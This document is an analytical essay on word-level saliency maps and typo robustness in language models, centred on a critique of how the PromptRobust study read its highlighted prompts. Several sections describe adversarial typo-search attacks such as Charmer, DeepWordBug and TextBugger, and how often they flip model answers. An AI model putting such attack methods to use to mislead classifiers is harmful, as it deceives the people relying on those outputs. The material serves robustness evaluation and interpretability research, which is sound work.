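| Word | Raw score, clean prompt | Score on clean map | Raw score, misspelled prompt | Score on misspelled map |
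|---|---|---|---|---|
| "awful" | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| "determine" / "Qetermine" | 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Lowest-scoring word | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The raw score of "awful" is 0.9 in both prompts, so the loss is equally sensitive to it in both. But "awful" fades to about half its former colour in the map of the prompt with the typo, because colours are scaled to the highest score in the prompt, which rose from 0.9 to 1.7. "Qetermine" is now the darkest word. A reader who compares the maps could mistake this change in colour for a sign that the typo has drawn the model away from the sentiment word.

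A word's colour can fade even when its raw score rises. If the raw score for "awful" had doubled to 1.8 and the one for "Qetermine" had reached 3.5, "awful" would still get a scaled score of 1.7/3.4 = 0.5 on the map for the misspelled prompt.

Min-max rescaling also gives every prompt a full range of colours, even when its words have nearly equal raw scores. For example, raw scores of 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012 become 0, 0.5 and 1. A word that scores 0 on the map may still have an effect, since the lowest-scoring word in the table has a raw score of 0.1.

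### How rescaling removes the model's confidence

The raw gradient of the loss contains information about the model's confidence. With two labels, let d be the logit of the true label minus the logit of the other label. The probability of the true label is p = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), and the loss is −log p. The slope of the loss with respect to d is −(1 − p), so the chain rule gives

∂L/∂e_i = −(1 − p) × ∂d/∂e_i

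The factor (1 − p) is the same for every token, and it stays the same when a program adds up a word's fragments. Write r for the norm of a word's summed gradients of d. The word's raw score is then (1 − p)r, and min-max rescaling gives

s′ = [(1 − p)r − (1 − p)r_min] / [(1 − p)r_max − (1 − p)r_min] = (r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

The factor 1 − p cancels when each prompt's scores are scaled to colours. Suppose the model gives the true label a probability of 0.98 for one prompt and 0.50 for another, and d is as sensitive to each word in the first prompt as in the second. Every raw score is 25 times as high in the second prompt, because 1 − p is 0.50 there and 0.02 in the first. The two maps are still identical, although the model is almost certain in the first case and evenly divided in the second.

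The factor also cancels when the loss covers the whole vocabulary. The gradient is then (1 − p) times a weighted average over all tokens other than the true label, so the two maps can differ only through that average.

Without the rescaling, the map of the confident prompt would look almost blank next to the other one, and a reader might think that every word had become more important in the other prompt. Using d as the target and printing p beside the map is better. The toolkit by Sarti and colleagues can show the probability of each generated token alongside the scores.

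### Choosing a colour scale

Unsigned scores need only one hue, running from white to full colour. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) uses red, with the score as the saturation, so a word scoring 0.25 is pale pink and a word scoring 1 is pure red.

Signed scores need two hues that meet at a neutral colour for zero. Schuff and colleagues use such a scale in a different kind of map, where a word is red if readers would probably overestimate its importance and blue if they would probably underestimate it. Min-max rescaling doesn't suit signed scores, because it moves the zero point. Scores of −1, 0 and 3 become 0, 0.25 and 1, which leaves the word that counts against the output uncoloured and gives some colour to the word that has no effect.

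Zhu and colleagues use deeper colour for higher scores, and their legend assigns green to right answers and red to wrong ones. A reader used to two-hue maps could think these colours show whether each word's score is positive or negative, but the scores are unsigned.

*Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that shows scores for tokens, words, sentences or paragraphs. It adds up the token scores in each segment and rescales the colours to match, so a long sentence with many small scores can be darker than a short one with a single high score. Users can also adjust the colour intensity to pick out the top segments, or to increase contrast when the scores are spread across many segments. Readers therefore need to know the settings to interpret the colours in a screenshot.

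### Making two maps comparable

Two maps are comparable only if they share a scale, so that the same colour stands for the same score in both. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) used a shared scale for its SHAP values, dividing them all by 0.405, the largest value in its data. In the invented example, dividing every score by 1.7 gives "awful" 0.53 on both maps, while "determine" gets 0.18 and "Qetermine" gets 1. The maps now show that the score for "awful" stayed the same and the score for "determine" rose when it was misspelled.

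The raw values should appear as well, because even a shared scale doesn't show how large the scores are. *DePass* prints them beside the normalised ones. Its raw values add up exactly to the output logit, so a reader can check whether a change in the scores matches a change in the output. The scores also need signs to show whether "Qetermine" counts for or against the right answer.

Sarti and colleagues provide a function that subtracts one map from another. In one example, a translation model turned the English "her" into the Dutch "zijn" ("his") in a sentence about a teacher losing her job. They compared this translation, which used the masculine "leraar" for "teacher", with a version that used the gender-neutral "leerkracht". They report a difference of 0.18 in the noun's score for the pronoun and a difference of 0.20 in the pronoun's probability. Subtraction requires the words of the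 two texts to line up, which is one reason to merge fragments first. Subtraction also can't restore signs that a norm has removed, so a positive difference between two norms shows only that the model became more sensitive to that word.

Even a clear difference between two maps may have little to do with the model's answers. Tenney and colleagues describe a developer investigating why a model got a maths problem wrong. In the map of the original prompt, the colour was spread evenly over the earlier answers. After the developer removed some calculation notes from the prompt, the colour was concentrated on the numbers that the model needed, but the model still got the sum wrong. If it had got the sum right, the two maps would have been a very persuasive explanation of why.

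In another example, a model recommended quiche to someone who couldn't eat eggs. The map led the developer to a solved example in the prompt that recommended onion soup to someone who disliked onions. This was a useful hint, and the developer could test it by correcting the example and running the model again.

### How people read coloured words

A well-designed map can still mislead if people read its colours incorrectly. Schuff and colleagues studied this in three experiments. Participants saw sentences with coloured words and rated from 1 to 7 how important one word had been to the model. In the first experiment, 50 people rated words in 150 English review sentences, which they believed a model had classified by sentiment. The colours were random, so they carried no information about a model. The second used random colours on German sentences, with 25 participants and a fact-checking task.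 The third had 60 participants and used integrated gradients scores from a real sentiment model.

The researchers fitted a statistical model that separated the effects of different factors on the ratings and allowed for people who gave higher ratings in general. Colour had by far the strongest effect, so participants broadly understood the maps, but several other factors also had significant effects.

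| Factor | English, random colours | German, random colours | English, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour intensity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No |
| How many sentences the person had already seen | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rank of the word's colour in its sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentiment of the word itself | Yes | Not tested | No |
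| Capitalisation | No | Yes | No |

In the first experiment, ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suggest that longer words seemed more important because they had a larger coloured area. If "awful" and "Qetermine" had the same colour, readers would probably tend to rate "Qetermine" higher because it is longer. Tenney and colleagues expected a similar bias in their tool but thought it was not a major issue, because short words such as "the" rarely had high scores and the important segments were still easy to spot. They describe that evidence as anecdotal, and the three experiments are stronger evidence that length matters.

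Participants gave higher importance ratings to strongly positive or negative words, apparently because they confused what mattered to the model with what would have mattered to them. One person rated a red full stop only 3 because they were unsure why punctuation would be important. This is another example of the gap between plausibility and faithfulness, because readers adjusted their ratings towards what they found plausible.

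The effect of rank is especially relevant when readers compare two prompts. Words with the same colour got lower ratings when other words in the sentence were darker, and participants commented that they judged the colours relative to each other. In the example with a shared scale, "awful" has a score of 0.53 on both maps but drops from first to second place, so some readers may still think it has become less important. However, the evidence for the rank effect is mixed, since it did not appear in the German experiment.

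Participants also seemed to distinguish sharply between words with a very pale colour and words with no visible colour, although the scores have no such break. Some found reasons for colours that were random. One saw a dark "it" in "took care of it" and concluded that the AI must be judging "it" by itself.

### Neighbouring words

Jacovi and colleagues asked whether the colour of one word changes how people judge the word next to it. They showed 100 people 150 sentences from Wikipedia and told them that a model was deciding whether each sentence was fact or non-fact. They analysed ratings from 64 participants who saw random colours and from 36 who saw SHAP values.

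When colours were random, the effect of a neighbouring word's colour depended on whether the two words formed a phrase. In "New York", a dark "New" made a moderately coloured "York" seem more important, and a pale "New" made it seem less important, which is called assimilation. Words that did not form a phrase showed contrast, so a dark neighbour made a word seem less important. Within a phrase, the word to the right had a significant effect when colours represented SHAP values, but not when they were random. Jacovi and colleagues suspect that this is because the SHAP values of neighbouring words depend on each other.

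These effects are small compared with the effect of colour itself. In the experiment with random colours, two of the three significant neighbour effects had p-values just below the usual threshold (0.038 and 0.049). The same experiment again found effects of word length and capitalisation but no significant effect of rank.

The running example contains such a phrase, "god awful". Assimilation occurred mainly for words with scores between 0.25 and 0.75, so a pale "god" should have little effect on how important "awful" seems on the clean map, where "awful" has a score of 1. On the misspelled map, min-max rescaling reduces "awful" to 0.5, and a pale "god" could make it seem even less important. "Qetermine" also has a capital letter that "determine" lacks, which might make it seem more important. Both predictions are guesses, because neither group of researchers tested misspellings as a factor,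 and all participants rated one sentence at a time instead of comparing two maps.

### Words with no obvious role

Even someone who reads the colours correctly may not understand why a word matters. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, studied words that seem to predict the wrong sentiment. In product reviews, "problems" predicts a positive label because people write "no more problems", and "fit" predicts a negative one because people mostly mention fit when a product doesn't fit.

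The researchers trained simple classifiers on Amazon reviews and picked words that were highly predictive but unintuitive. They showed these words one at a time, without coloured text, to 300 people in six groups. Each person guessed whether a word predicted positive or negative reviews, described situations in which it would, and judged whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. The correct answer to the last question was always yes.

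Without help, participants guessed the sentiment correctly 50% of the time and got both the sentiment and the last question right 25% of the time, no better than chance. This was partly because Qu and colleagues had deliberately chosen words likely to confuse people. A pie chart of the positive and negative reviews containing the word improved both results, but it didn't make participants significantly better at describing valid situations, and they didn't find the system more understandable or trustworthy. The best results came from combining the chart with example reviews or common phrases. No version made participants more confident in their answers.

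An unsigned saliency map gives the reader less information than the pie chart did, because it doesn't show which label a word points to. The instruction words in a sentiment prompt are even harder to interpret. "Determine" has no sentiment in any context, so a reader who sees it in a deep colour has to guess why, and a typo is an obvious guess.

### Attempts to correct misreadings

Schuff and colleagues tried to compensate for the biases by changing the colours. They used the statistical model from their first experiment to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then repeatedly made the overrated words paler and the underrated ones darker. Estimated with the same model, this removed 94.9% of the bias in "Great people!" and 84.3% in "I remain unhappy."

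The results with people were weaker. In the third experiment, each participant saw 50 sentences with ordinary colours, 50 with corrected colours and 50 with bar charts. The corrected colours stopped ratings from drifting as participants saw more sentences, but replaced the original word-length bias with a different one that the researchers considered equally distorting.

The bar charts showed each word's bar in a separate area with fixed limits of 0 and 1, so long words didn't get more ink than short ones, and this eliminated the effect of word length. Schuff and colleagues also expected the fixed limits to stop people from judging words relative to each other, but the effect of rank and most of the other biases remained. Bars would still be a sensible choice for comparing two prompts, because they can show signed raw scores on a common axis.

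*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes alternatives to scoring words one at a time. Some explanations score pairs of tokens, and others link whole spans of text because isolated pairs may not make sense to a reader. Spans could help with phrases such as "god awful", but they would make it harder to judge a single misspelled word.

People may also want more than highlighting. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) studied tools for spotting fake reviews. The vast majority of participants judged word highlighting negatively, mainly complaining that it had no explicit connection to the system's reasoning. A few valued it for quick reading, and several suggested combining selective highlighting with a written explanation. This might be more satisfying to read, but the written explanation's faithfulness would need separate testing.

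## What does a typo do to the model's input, and how often does it still cause an error?

A language model receives text only as tokens, the pieces that a program called a tokeniser cuts it into. Changing one letter in a word can change all of the word's tokens, so a model given "Qetermine" can't work from the eight correct letters to "determine" as a person would.

### How a tokeniser splits a misspelled word

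A tokeniser has a fixed vocabulary. According to *TokDrift* (2025), a study of models that write code, most language models first split text into chunks such as words and punctuation marks, then apply byte-level byte-pair encoding to each chunk. DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 and GPT-OSS use similar versions of this scheme.

Byte-pair encoding splits text into single bytes (one for each ordinary English letter), then joins neighbouring pieces by following a ranked list of merges. The list is built by counting which pieces often occur together in a large collection of text, so common words usually become single tokens. Suppose the list has six merges, in this order: d+o, c+t, do+ct, o+r, doct+or, r+o. The first five turn "doctor" into one token. With the typo "doctro", the first three still build "doct", but the next two don't apply because "o" no longer comes before "r". The last merge makes "ro",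 leaving two tokens, "doct" and "ro". This list is invented, but *TokSuite* (2025) shows GPT-2's tokeniser splitting "doctro" the same way.

The same source includes an example with newer tokenisers. Llama 3.2's tokeniser splits the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("day count") into two tokens. If the typist puts the space one letter late, as in "güns ayısı", the tokeniser produces the four tokens "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı". GPT-4o's tokeniser produces four tokens for both versions, but only the last token is the same in both.

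The fragments can also be misleading. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), "young" is a single token, but the typo "youneg" is split into "you" and "neg". The model then receives the embedding of "you", a very common word unrelated to age.

*Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) found that models generally do better on inputs in which no word is split, which offers some support for the idea that typos cause errors by breaking words into pieces. But tokenisers also split correctly spelled words, mostly rare or long ones such as "unhappiness", and inputs without such words may simply be easier.

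In *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of unusual token splits separately from misspellings. They split the words in problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, into unusual tokens without changing any letters. Cutting each word at a random point lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-30B only from 94.1% to 93.5%, and that of Llama-3.1-70B from 93.6% to 93.2%. With every character as a separate token, the two models still scored 91.4% and 88.3%. The much smaller Qwen3-0.6B fell from 58.9% to 24.0%.

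A large model therefore copes well with fragments that spell the right word, but less well with fragments that mix right and wrong letters. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted the letter "A" after every character, accuracy fell to 3.2%, lower than when they inserted two. They found that the tokeniser often merged a single "A" with its neighbours into one token. When they forced each character to be its own token, inserting one "A" was no longer worse than inserting two.

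### Lining up the two prompts

A misspelled prompt usually has more tokens than the clean one. Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, simulated typing mistakes in SST-2 reviews and found that BERT's inputs grew by 29.8% on average at a typo rate of 40%. The tenth score in the clean prompt's saliency map may therefore belong to a different word than the tenth score in the misspelled prompt's map. If "Serving" is one token and "Servign" is three, every later token, including "awful", moves two places along.

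To compare the maps, a program has to record which characters each token covers, group the tokens into words, merge their scores, and then pair the words. Pairing is easy in the running example because all seven typos fall inside a word, so both instructions have the same number of words in the same order. It is harder when a typo adds or removes a space, since "godawful" has to be paired with "god" and "awful" together.

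The merging rule matters here because the tokeniser may have split only one word of the pair. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution*, note that "boston" stays whole while "bosfon" becomes three pieces, and they score a word by the average of its fragments' gradient norms. Unlike adding, averaging doesn't raise a word's score just because it has more fragments, but it can understate the effect of one influential fragment. For example, a word whose three fragments have norms of 3, 0 and 0 scores only 1.

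Even when the words line up, "awful" sits at a later position in the misspelled prompt, and its score could change for that reason alone. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* describes a useful control, in which the model receives the correct word as two tokens, "y" and "oung", to match the two tokens of "youneg". A saliency map of the clean prompt with matching splits would show how much of a change in score comes from the extra tokens and how much from the wrong letters.

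With this control, the experimenter could also use integrated gradients with the clean prompt as the baseline, which requires prompts of equal length. They would first have to check that the model still answers correctly with the forced splits. A large model probably would, given the small losses on GSM8K.

A typo usually changes less of the input when a model reads bytes or characters instead of subword tokens. ByT5 reads both "doctor" and "doctro" as six units, and only the last two differ. Replacing one English letter with another also leaves the length unchanged, while inserting or deleting a letter shifts every later unit by one position.

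Tang and colleagues tested PIXEL, a model that processes text as an image. Typos hardly changed the length of its input, and at the 40% typo rate it lost only 3.5% of its clean accuracy on SST-2, compared with 20.4% for BERT. However, PIXEL was less accurate to begin with, scoring 85.9% on clean reviews to BERT's 92.3% in their comparison of training methods. The two models also differ in more than their input format, so the experiment can't show that tokenisation accounts for the whole gap.

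### Kinds of edit

The running example contains the four basic edits: a swap, an insertion, a deletion and several replacements. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) add repetition ("heartts") and changes of case. To keep their typos realistic, they never delete a word's first or last letter, and they replace letters only with neighbours on the keyboard, as in "Prime Monister".

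None of the four replacements in the running example follows the keyboard rule. Q is not near D on the keyboard, and few people would type a capital B in the middle of "sentiment". Such typos may be harder to read than the ones people make.

Other edits barely resemble typos. A look-alike edit replaces a character with one of similar shape, such as "o" with a zero. Zhuo and colleagues also insert variation selectors, which are invisible characters in Unicode, the international standard for encoding text. The text looks the same to a person, but the string the tokeniser processes may be several times longer. In a third test, they shuffle all the letters of a word, so that "world" might become "rodlw".

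Researchers often measure a change by its edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. "Hello" and "Helo" are one edit apart. Swapping two letters usually counts as two edits, so the clean and misspelled instructions in the running example are eight edits apart, although only seven words differ.

### Random typos and searched-for typos

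Two studies can use the same kinds of edit and still measure different things, depending on how they choose the typos. Testing random typos estimates how often a typing mistake will cause an error, whereas using a program to try many typos and keep the most harmful shows how much damage the worst ones it can find will do.

The sample in the running example has 39 characters. With an alphabet of 26 letters, a space and a hyphen, a little over 2,000 texts are one edit away from it, and millions are two edits away. Suppose that 20 of the single edits would make a model answer wrongly. A random typo would then cause an error about 1% of the time, while a search through all the single edits would always find an error. A model can therefore be reliable in everyday use and still fail whenever someone searches for a typo that causes an error.

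Searching for damaging typos was very effective against earlier models. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Charmer, a program that repeatedly makes the single edit that raises the loss most. It turned 98.5% of a BERT news-topic classifier's correct answers into wrong ones, with an average of 3.7 edits. DeepWordBug, the program behind "Qetermine", did so for 60.5%, with an average of 11.8 edits. Charmer also succeeded more than 95% of the time against classifiers built on Llama 2 and Vicuna, two language models from 2023. It edited only the samples to be classified, not the instructions.

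### How often typos cause errors now

A few ordinary typos in the instruction of a sentiment prompt will probably cause an error only rarely in a large current model. This is uncertain because the tests from 2026 mostly cover other tasks, and they alter the text to be processed more often than the instruction. Errors are still common in small models and in older classifiers such as BERT, and they become common in large models when a high share of the words contain typos.

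The experiment closest to the running example is in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025), where Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues searched for harmful edits to the instructions of three classification tasks, including SST-2. They left the label words intact. One of their misspelled instructions begins "Evaluane the sentiment" and later has "clahsify". Across the three tasks, character edits reduced the accuracy of two fairly small models, Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large, by an average of 7.7% relative to their accuracy with the unedited instructions. The average loss on SST-2 was 13.4%, but that figure also includes edits that replaced whole words, which reduced accuracy more.

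The accuracy loss from character edits fell to 1.6% when the researchers had each model correct the instruction before using it. The models could evidently recover most of the misspelled words, though they hadn't always done so while classifying. With both kinds of edit combined, Llama 3 lost 19.2% of its accuracy, compared with 5.9% for Flan-T5, an older and smaller model.

Results on other kinds of classification vary widely between models. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested how well models identify what a user wants from a short request. Among the 28 models with reasonable accuracy on clean text, random typos lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points and the others' by between 6.9 and 26. Even the model with the highest clean accuracy lost nearly nine times as much as Qwen2.5-7B. The exact ranking is unreliable, because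 the test used 500 requests and a single random set of typos, and a loss of 1.3 points is only six or seven requests.

Some losses are much smaller. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a test of six models on French text, heavy keyboard typos lowered scores by 0.89 to 4.02 points. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares tools for finding personal data in text. On misspelled data, a language model scored 0.869 out of 1, and two older tools scored 0.659 and 0.522. The study suggests that the language model handles misspellings better because its training text from the internet contained many of them.

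*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for leading commercial models on six multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. Each word had a 50% chance of a typo, far more than most people would make. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 78.6% to 74.4%, and GPT-5's from 74.0% to 64.7%. Open models from the Llama and Qwen families lost between 7.1 and 9.3 points when the prompt had no solved examples. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better with more, and newer models have since replaced both commercial ones.

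However, reasoning may not help much. When Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step, its average loss from typos and two other kinds of edit shrank only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

Zhuo and colleagues used the heaviest typos. They chose a share of the words in each GSM8K problem and applied a deletion, a replacement, a swap and an insertion to each one, so "world" might become "w0adl". They didn't alter the instruction. The table gives accuracy for five of the models they tested.

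| Model | Clean | Typos in 30% of words | Typos in all words | All words shuffled | One invisible character after each visible one | Three after each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 74.8% | 16.0% | 90.4% | 88.5% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3% | 69.0% | 11.9% | 82.6% | 82.2% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, without extended reasoning | 94.8% | 50.3% | 3.3% | 71.6% | 66.3% | 19.9% |
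| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6% | 62.5% | 6.9% | 35.8% | 10.0% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% | 45.9% | 2.0% | 14.0% | 18.8% | 0.7% |

DeepSeek-Reasoner solved nine in ten problems with every eligible word scrambled, in text that most people would find very hard to read. The typos did more damage because they remove letters as well as moving them, and reordering can't restore a missing letter. None of the four edits, used alone, lowered accuracy by more than 40%, even with every eligible word altered. Deletions did the most harm and insertions the least.

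The models often wrote out a corrected version of the problem before solving it. With typos in 30% of words, Qwen3-30B produced a correct version in 67.3% of its replies, and 70% of those replies reached the right answer, compared with only 4% when its version contained mistakes. But telling the model to rewrite the problem made little difference. It scored 48.7% with that instruction and 47.6% when told not to rewrite. The rewriting seems to be mainly a sign that the model has already recognised the words. This is relevant to sentiment prompts, which usually ask for a one-word answer and leave no room for a corrected copy.

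A typo is also much more likely to cause an error in a maths problem than in a film review. One unreadable quantity can make the problem unsolvable, while a review often contains several clues to its sentiment, and the instruction to classify it only has to convey that the model should choose between two labels. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) supports this distinction, as it found that typos did the most harm on reasoning tasks across the 18 models tested. It also found that larger models were not consistently more robust, so size alone is a poor guide to which models will still make these errors.

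Typos greatly reduce the accuracy of BERT and similar models on sentiment classification. Moradi and Samwald found that random typos in film reviews lowered BERT's accuracy from 92.2% to between 75.5% and 78.3%, depending on the kind of edit. Tang and colleagues also used BERT when they measured the 20.4% loss five years later, so their result doesn't show that current language models have the same weakness.

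Counting wrong answers can miss some effects of typos. In the French tests, heavy typos reduced Gemma-3-27B's accuracy less than light ones did, but its loss on the true label still increased. Typos also reduced accuracy less in larger models than in smaller ones, but they did not necessarily increase this loss less. Zhu and colleagues computed their maps from this loss, so a typo could noticeably change a map's raw scores while the model still gives the right answer.

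## What did the PromptRobust study conclude from its highlighted prompts?

Zhu and colleagues posted the first version of their study in June 2023 and the fifth in July 2024, when its title changed from PromptBench to PromptRobust. They now use the name PromptBench for a broader software library that evaluates language models. All the models tested date from 2023 or earlier, so the study's error rates are a poor guide to current models.

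PromptRobust concluded that perturbed prompts cause models to "shift their focus towards the perturbed elements thus producing wrong responses". This means both that colour in the maps moves from the sample to the altered words and that this shift causes the error. The causal claim could be wrong even if the maps are accurate.

### How the study chose its typos

The study covered 13 datasets and nine models, but the researchers dropped three of the models because they did so badly with unaltered instructions. For each dataset, Zhu and colleagues wrote ten instructions that give the model a role, such as "Serving as a sentiment evaluation model", and ten that only describe the task. They also made a version of each with three solved examples. They then kept the three most accurate instructions of each type and altered them with seven methods.

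Two of PromptRobust's seven attack methods, TextBugger and DeepWordBug, change characters within words. TextFooler and BertAttack replace words with similar ones, while CheckList and StressTest add irrelevant text to the end of the instruction. For the seventh, Semantic, the researchers wrote instructions in six other languages and translated them into English.

TextBugger chose words the same way as DeepWordBug, starting with those whose removal lowered accuracy most. Both programs left the label words, the solved examples and the samples unchanged. They tried several misspellings of each word and measured the damage, stopping when it was large enough or there was nothing left to try. Each altered instruction took about 100 passes through the dataset on average. This was too expensive for GPT-4, so the researchers tested it with instructions altered to mislead ChatGPT.

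Zhu and colleagues wanted the altered instructions to resemble mistakes that users might make. Five people checked whether a random sample of 100 still meant the same as the originals, and they accepted at least 85%. One accepted instruction included the words "deciRe if it is grammXatically correct". That is readable, but few people would type it by accident, so the test is better evidence that the meaning survived than that the typos are realistic. Leaving out the rejected instructions didn't reduce the harm from typos on SST-2.

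### How much accuracy fell

The study reports a relative loss:

loss = 1 − (accuracy with the altered instruction / accuracy with the clean instruction)

On SST-2, the average loss was 0.25 for TextBugger and 0.18 for DeepWordBug, with standard deviations of 0.39 and 0.33. A loss of 0.25 would take a model from 92% accuracy to 69%. Because the loss can't exceed 1, such large standard deviations suggest that a few combinations of model and instruction lost most of their accuracy while many others lost little.

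Much of the variation was between models. In the table below, the typo columns show averages over all the tasks each model attempted, which were nine of the 13 datasets for Vicuna and Llama 2. The SST-2 loss combines all seven methods.

| Model | Loss from TextBugger | Loss from DeepWordBug | SST-2 loss, all methods | SST-2 accuracy, clean instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 21.1% |
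| Llama 2 13B | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 90.3% |
| ChatGPT | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 92.9% |
| Flan-T5-large | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 94.8% |
| Flan-UL2 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 95.9% |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 96.1% |

Vicuna accounts for more than half of the total SST-2 loss. The average loss over the other five models is about 0.14, compared with 0.26 over all six. Vicuna's accuracy with clean instructions was 21%, while guessing between the two labels would give about 50%, so many of its replies probably contained neither label even without typos.

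GPT-4's low losses from typos are also hard to interpret, because the search had targeted a different model, and typos that harm one model often do little to another. When Zhu and colleagues took the most harmful DeepWordBug instructions for one model and gave them to ChatGPT, Flan-T5-large or Flan-UL2, the average loss was between 0 and 0.03. The harm seems to depend heavily on the particular model. This is evidence against the idea that misspelled words distract models simply by looking odd, since such words should then distract most models.

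### The six pairs of maps

The study includes six pairs of maps, only one of which involves typos. In the first four pairs, the model was right with the clean instruction and wrong with the altered one. In the last two, the reverse was true.

| Change to the instruction | Sample | Change in the answer | How Zhu and colleagues read the maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar words, such as "compliment" for "sentiment" | A review mentioning "the lazy people behind the camera" | Negative to positive | Focus leaves "lazy" for the instruction |
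| A random string added | "good film, but very glum" | Positive to negative | The string reduces focus on "good" |
| Seven typos | "this was god awful" | Negative to no usable label | Focus moves from "awful" to "Qetermine" |
| Different wording | "bad" | Negative to positive | No specific comment |
| A random string added | Two questions about what language something is in | Equivalent to not equivalent | Focus on key words and labels becomes sharper |
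| "and true is true" added | Two sentences about a minnow and a duck | Entailment to not entailment | Focus on "not_entailment" rises, and "minnow" and "duck" keep theirs |

All six pairs show gradient-norm scores ("Attention by Gradient"), not deletion scores.

Zhu and colleagues don't spell out the interpretation step by step, but doing so makes it more persuasive. None of the seven typos damaged the word "awful", and together they caused the changed answer if the model's replies don't vary at random. If the loss also becomes less sensitive to "awful" and more sensitive to "Qetermine", the model's rating of "negative" may depend less on the review and more on a garbled word in the instruction.

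A similar explanation could apply to the other pairs. The altered instruction draws the model's focus from "lazy" in the first failure and from "good" in the second, while "minnow" and "duck" keep the model's focus in a case where the answer improves. This suggests a general rule that a model answers correctly when its output depends mainly on the words that decide the task, and that alterations cause errors by weakening that dependence. The rule is plausible, and if it holds, correcting "Qetermine" should restore both the high score for "awful" and the right answer.

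### No count over the dataset

Six examples can show that a pattern occurs, but not how often. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many maps they examined, or how often the darkest word was one of the altered words. They chose the first four pairs because the model's answer had changed from right to wrong, and they include no map of a prompt with typos for which the model still answered correctly.

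There would have been many such prompts, because the same misspelled instruction precedes every review. Suppose a model classifies 90% of the 872 SST-2 reviews correctly with a clean instruction, or about 785. DeepWordBug's average relative loss of 0.18 would reduce that to about 644, and all 872 prompts would contain "Qetermine". If that word were as dark in the 644 correct cases as in the errors, its colour couldn't explain why the model misclassified some reviews and not others.

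Elsewhere in the study, Zhu and colleagues did count words, to test whether some make an instruction more robust. They used altered instructions made with Flan-T5-large. On a grammar dataset, instructions containing "acting", "answering" or "detection" held up better than ones containing "analyze", "answer" or "assess". On a dataset of paraphrases, however, robust and vulnerable instructions had largely the same words. The researchers reasonably concluded that a word's effect depends on its context. They did not run a comparable check of their reading of the saliency maps on a second dataset, which is a good reason to treat that reading with caution.

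### An answer with no label

The error in the only typo example was a missing label. Zhu and colleagues explain this kind of error in two ways. When they discuss the maps, they say typos diverted the model's attention from "awful". When they discuss incorrect replies, they cite "None of the above choices" as evidence that the model failed to understand the input.

If the model understood the task but gave little weight to "awful", it should still have chosen a label, perhaps even the right one, since "i had to look away" also sounds negative. But if it didn't understand that it had to choose between two labels, it could have recognised that the review was negative and still given an unusable reply. The missing label fits this second explanation better, and that explanation doesn't require any loss of focus on "awful".

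We can't settle this from the accuracy figures, because "positive" and "None of the above choices" count equally as errors when the true label is "negative". It would have been useful to know how many of the errors caused by DeepWordBug were wrong labels and how many were missing labels. If most were missing, a theory about how the model weighs evidence in the review would be about the wrong problem.

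The results for solved examples offer some indirect evidence about this. Across all tasks and all seven methods, the average loss was 0.21 for instructions with solved examples and 0.33 or 0.34 for those without, depending on whether they gave the model a role. The solved examples were never altered and show the model what an answer should look like, so they might help by replacing information lost from the damaged instruction. But they could also help in other ways, and the averages don't separate typos from the other alterations.

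The example with similar words also has another explanation. BertAttack changed "sentiment analysis tool" to "compliment analysis tool" and "classify this statement" to "mood this statement", so the instruction was no longer a clear request for the review's sentiment. The model may have answered "positive" because the request had changed, regardless of any change in the score for "lazy".

### The typos were in important words

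DeepWordBug misspelled words that it had already ranked as important. If saliency scores measure importance well, these words should score higher than the rest of the instruction even when they are spelled correctly. Part of the colour on "Qetermine" therefore comes from how the word was chosen rather than from the typo.

Apart from the two labels, the instruction in the running example has eight words of five letters or more: "Serving", "sentiment", "evaluation", "model", "determine", "given", "statement" and "Classify". DeepWordBug misspelled all of them except "model". The other unchanged words are "as", "a", "if", "the", "is" and "or". If a map's darkest instruction colour fell on one of the eight long words at random, it would have a seven in eight chance of marking a misspelled one.

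A high score for "Qetermine" could still be correct. DeepWordBug ranked "determine" as important because removing it lowered accuracy, and a map that colours the word deeply may reflect the same importance. If so, the map mostly repeats what the search had already measured and isn't independent evidence that the typo drew the model's focus away from the review.

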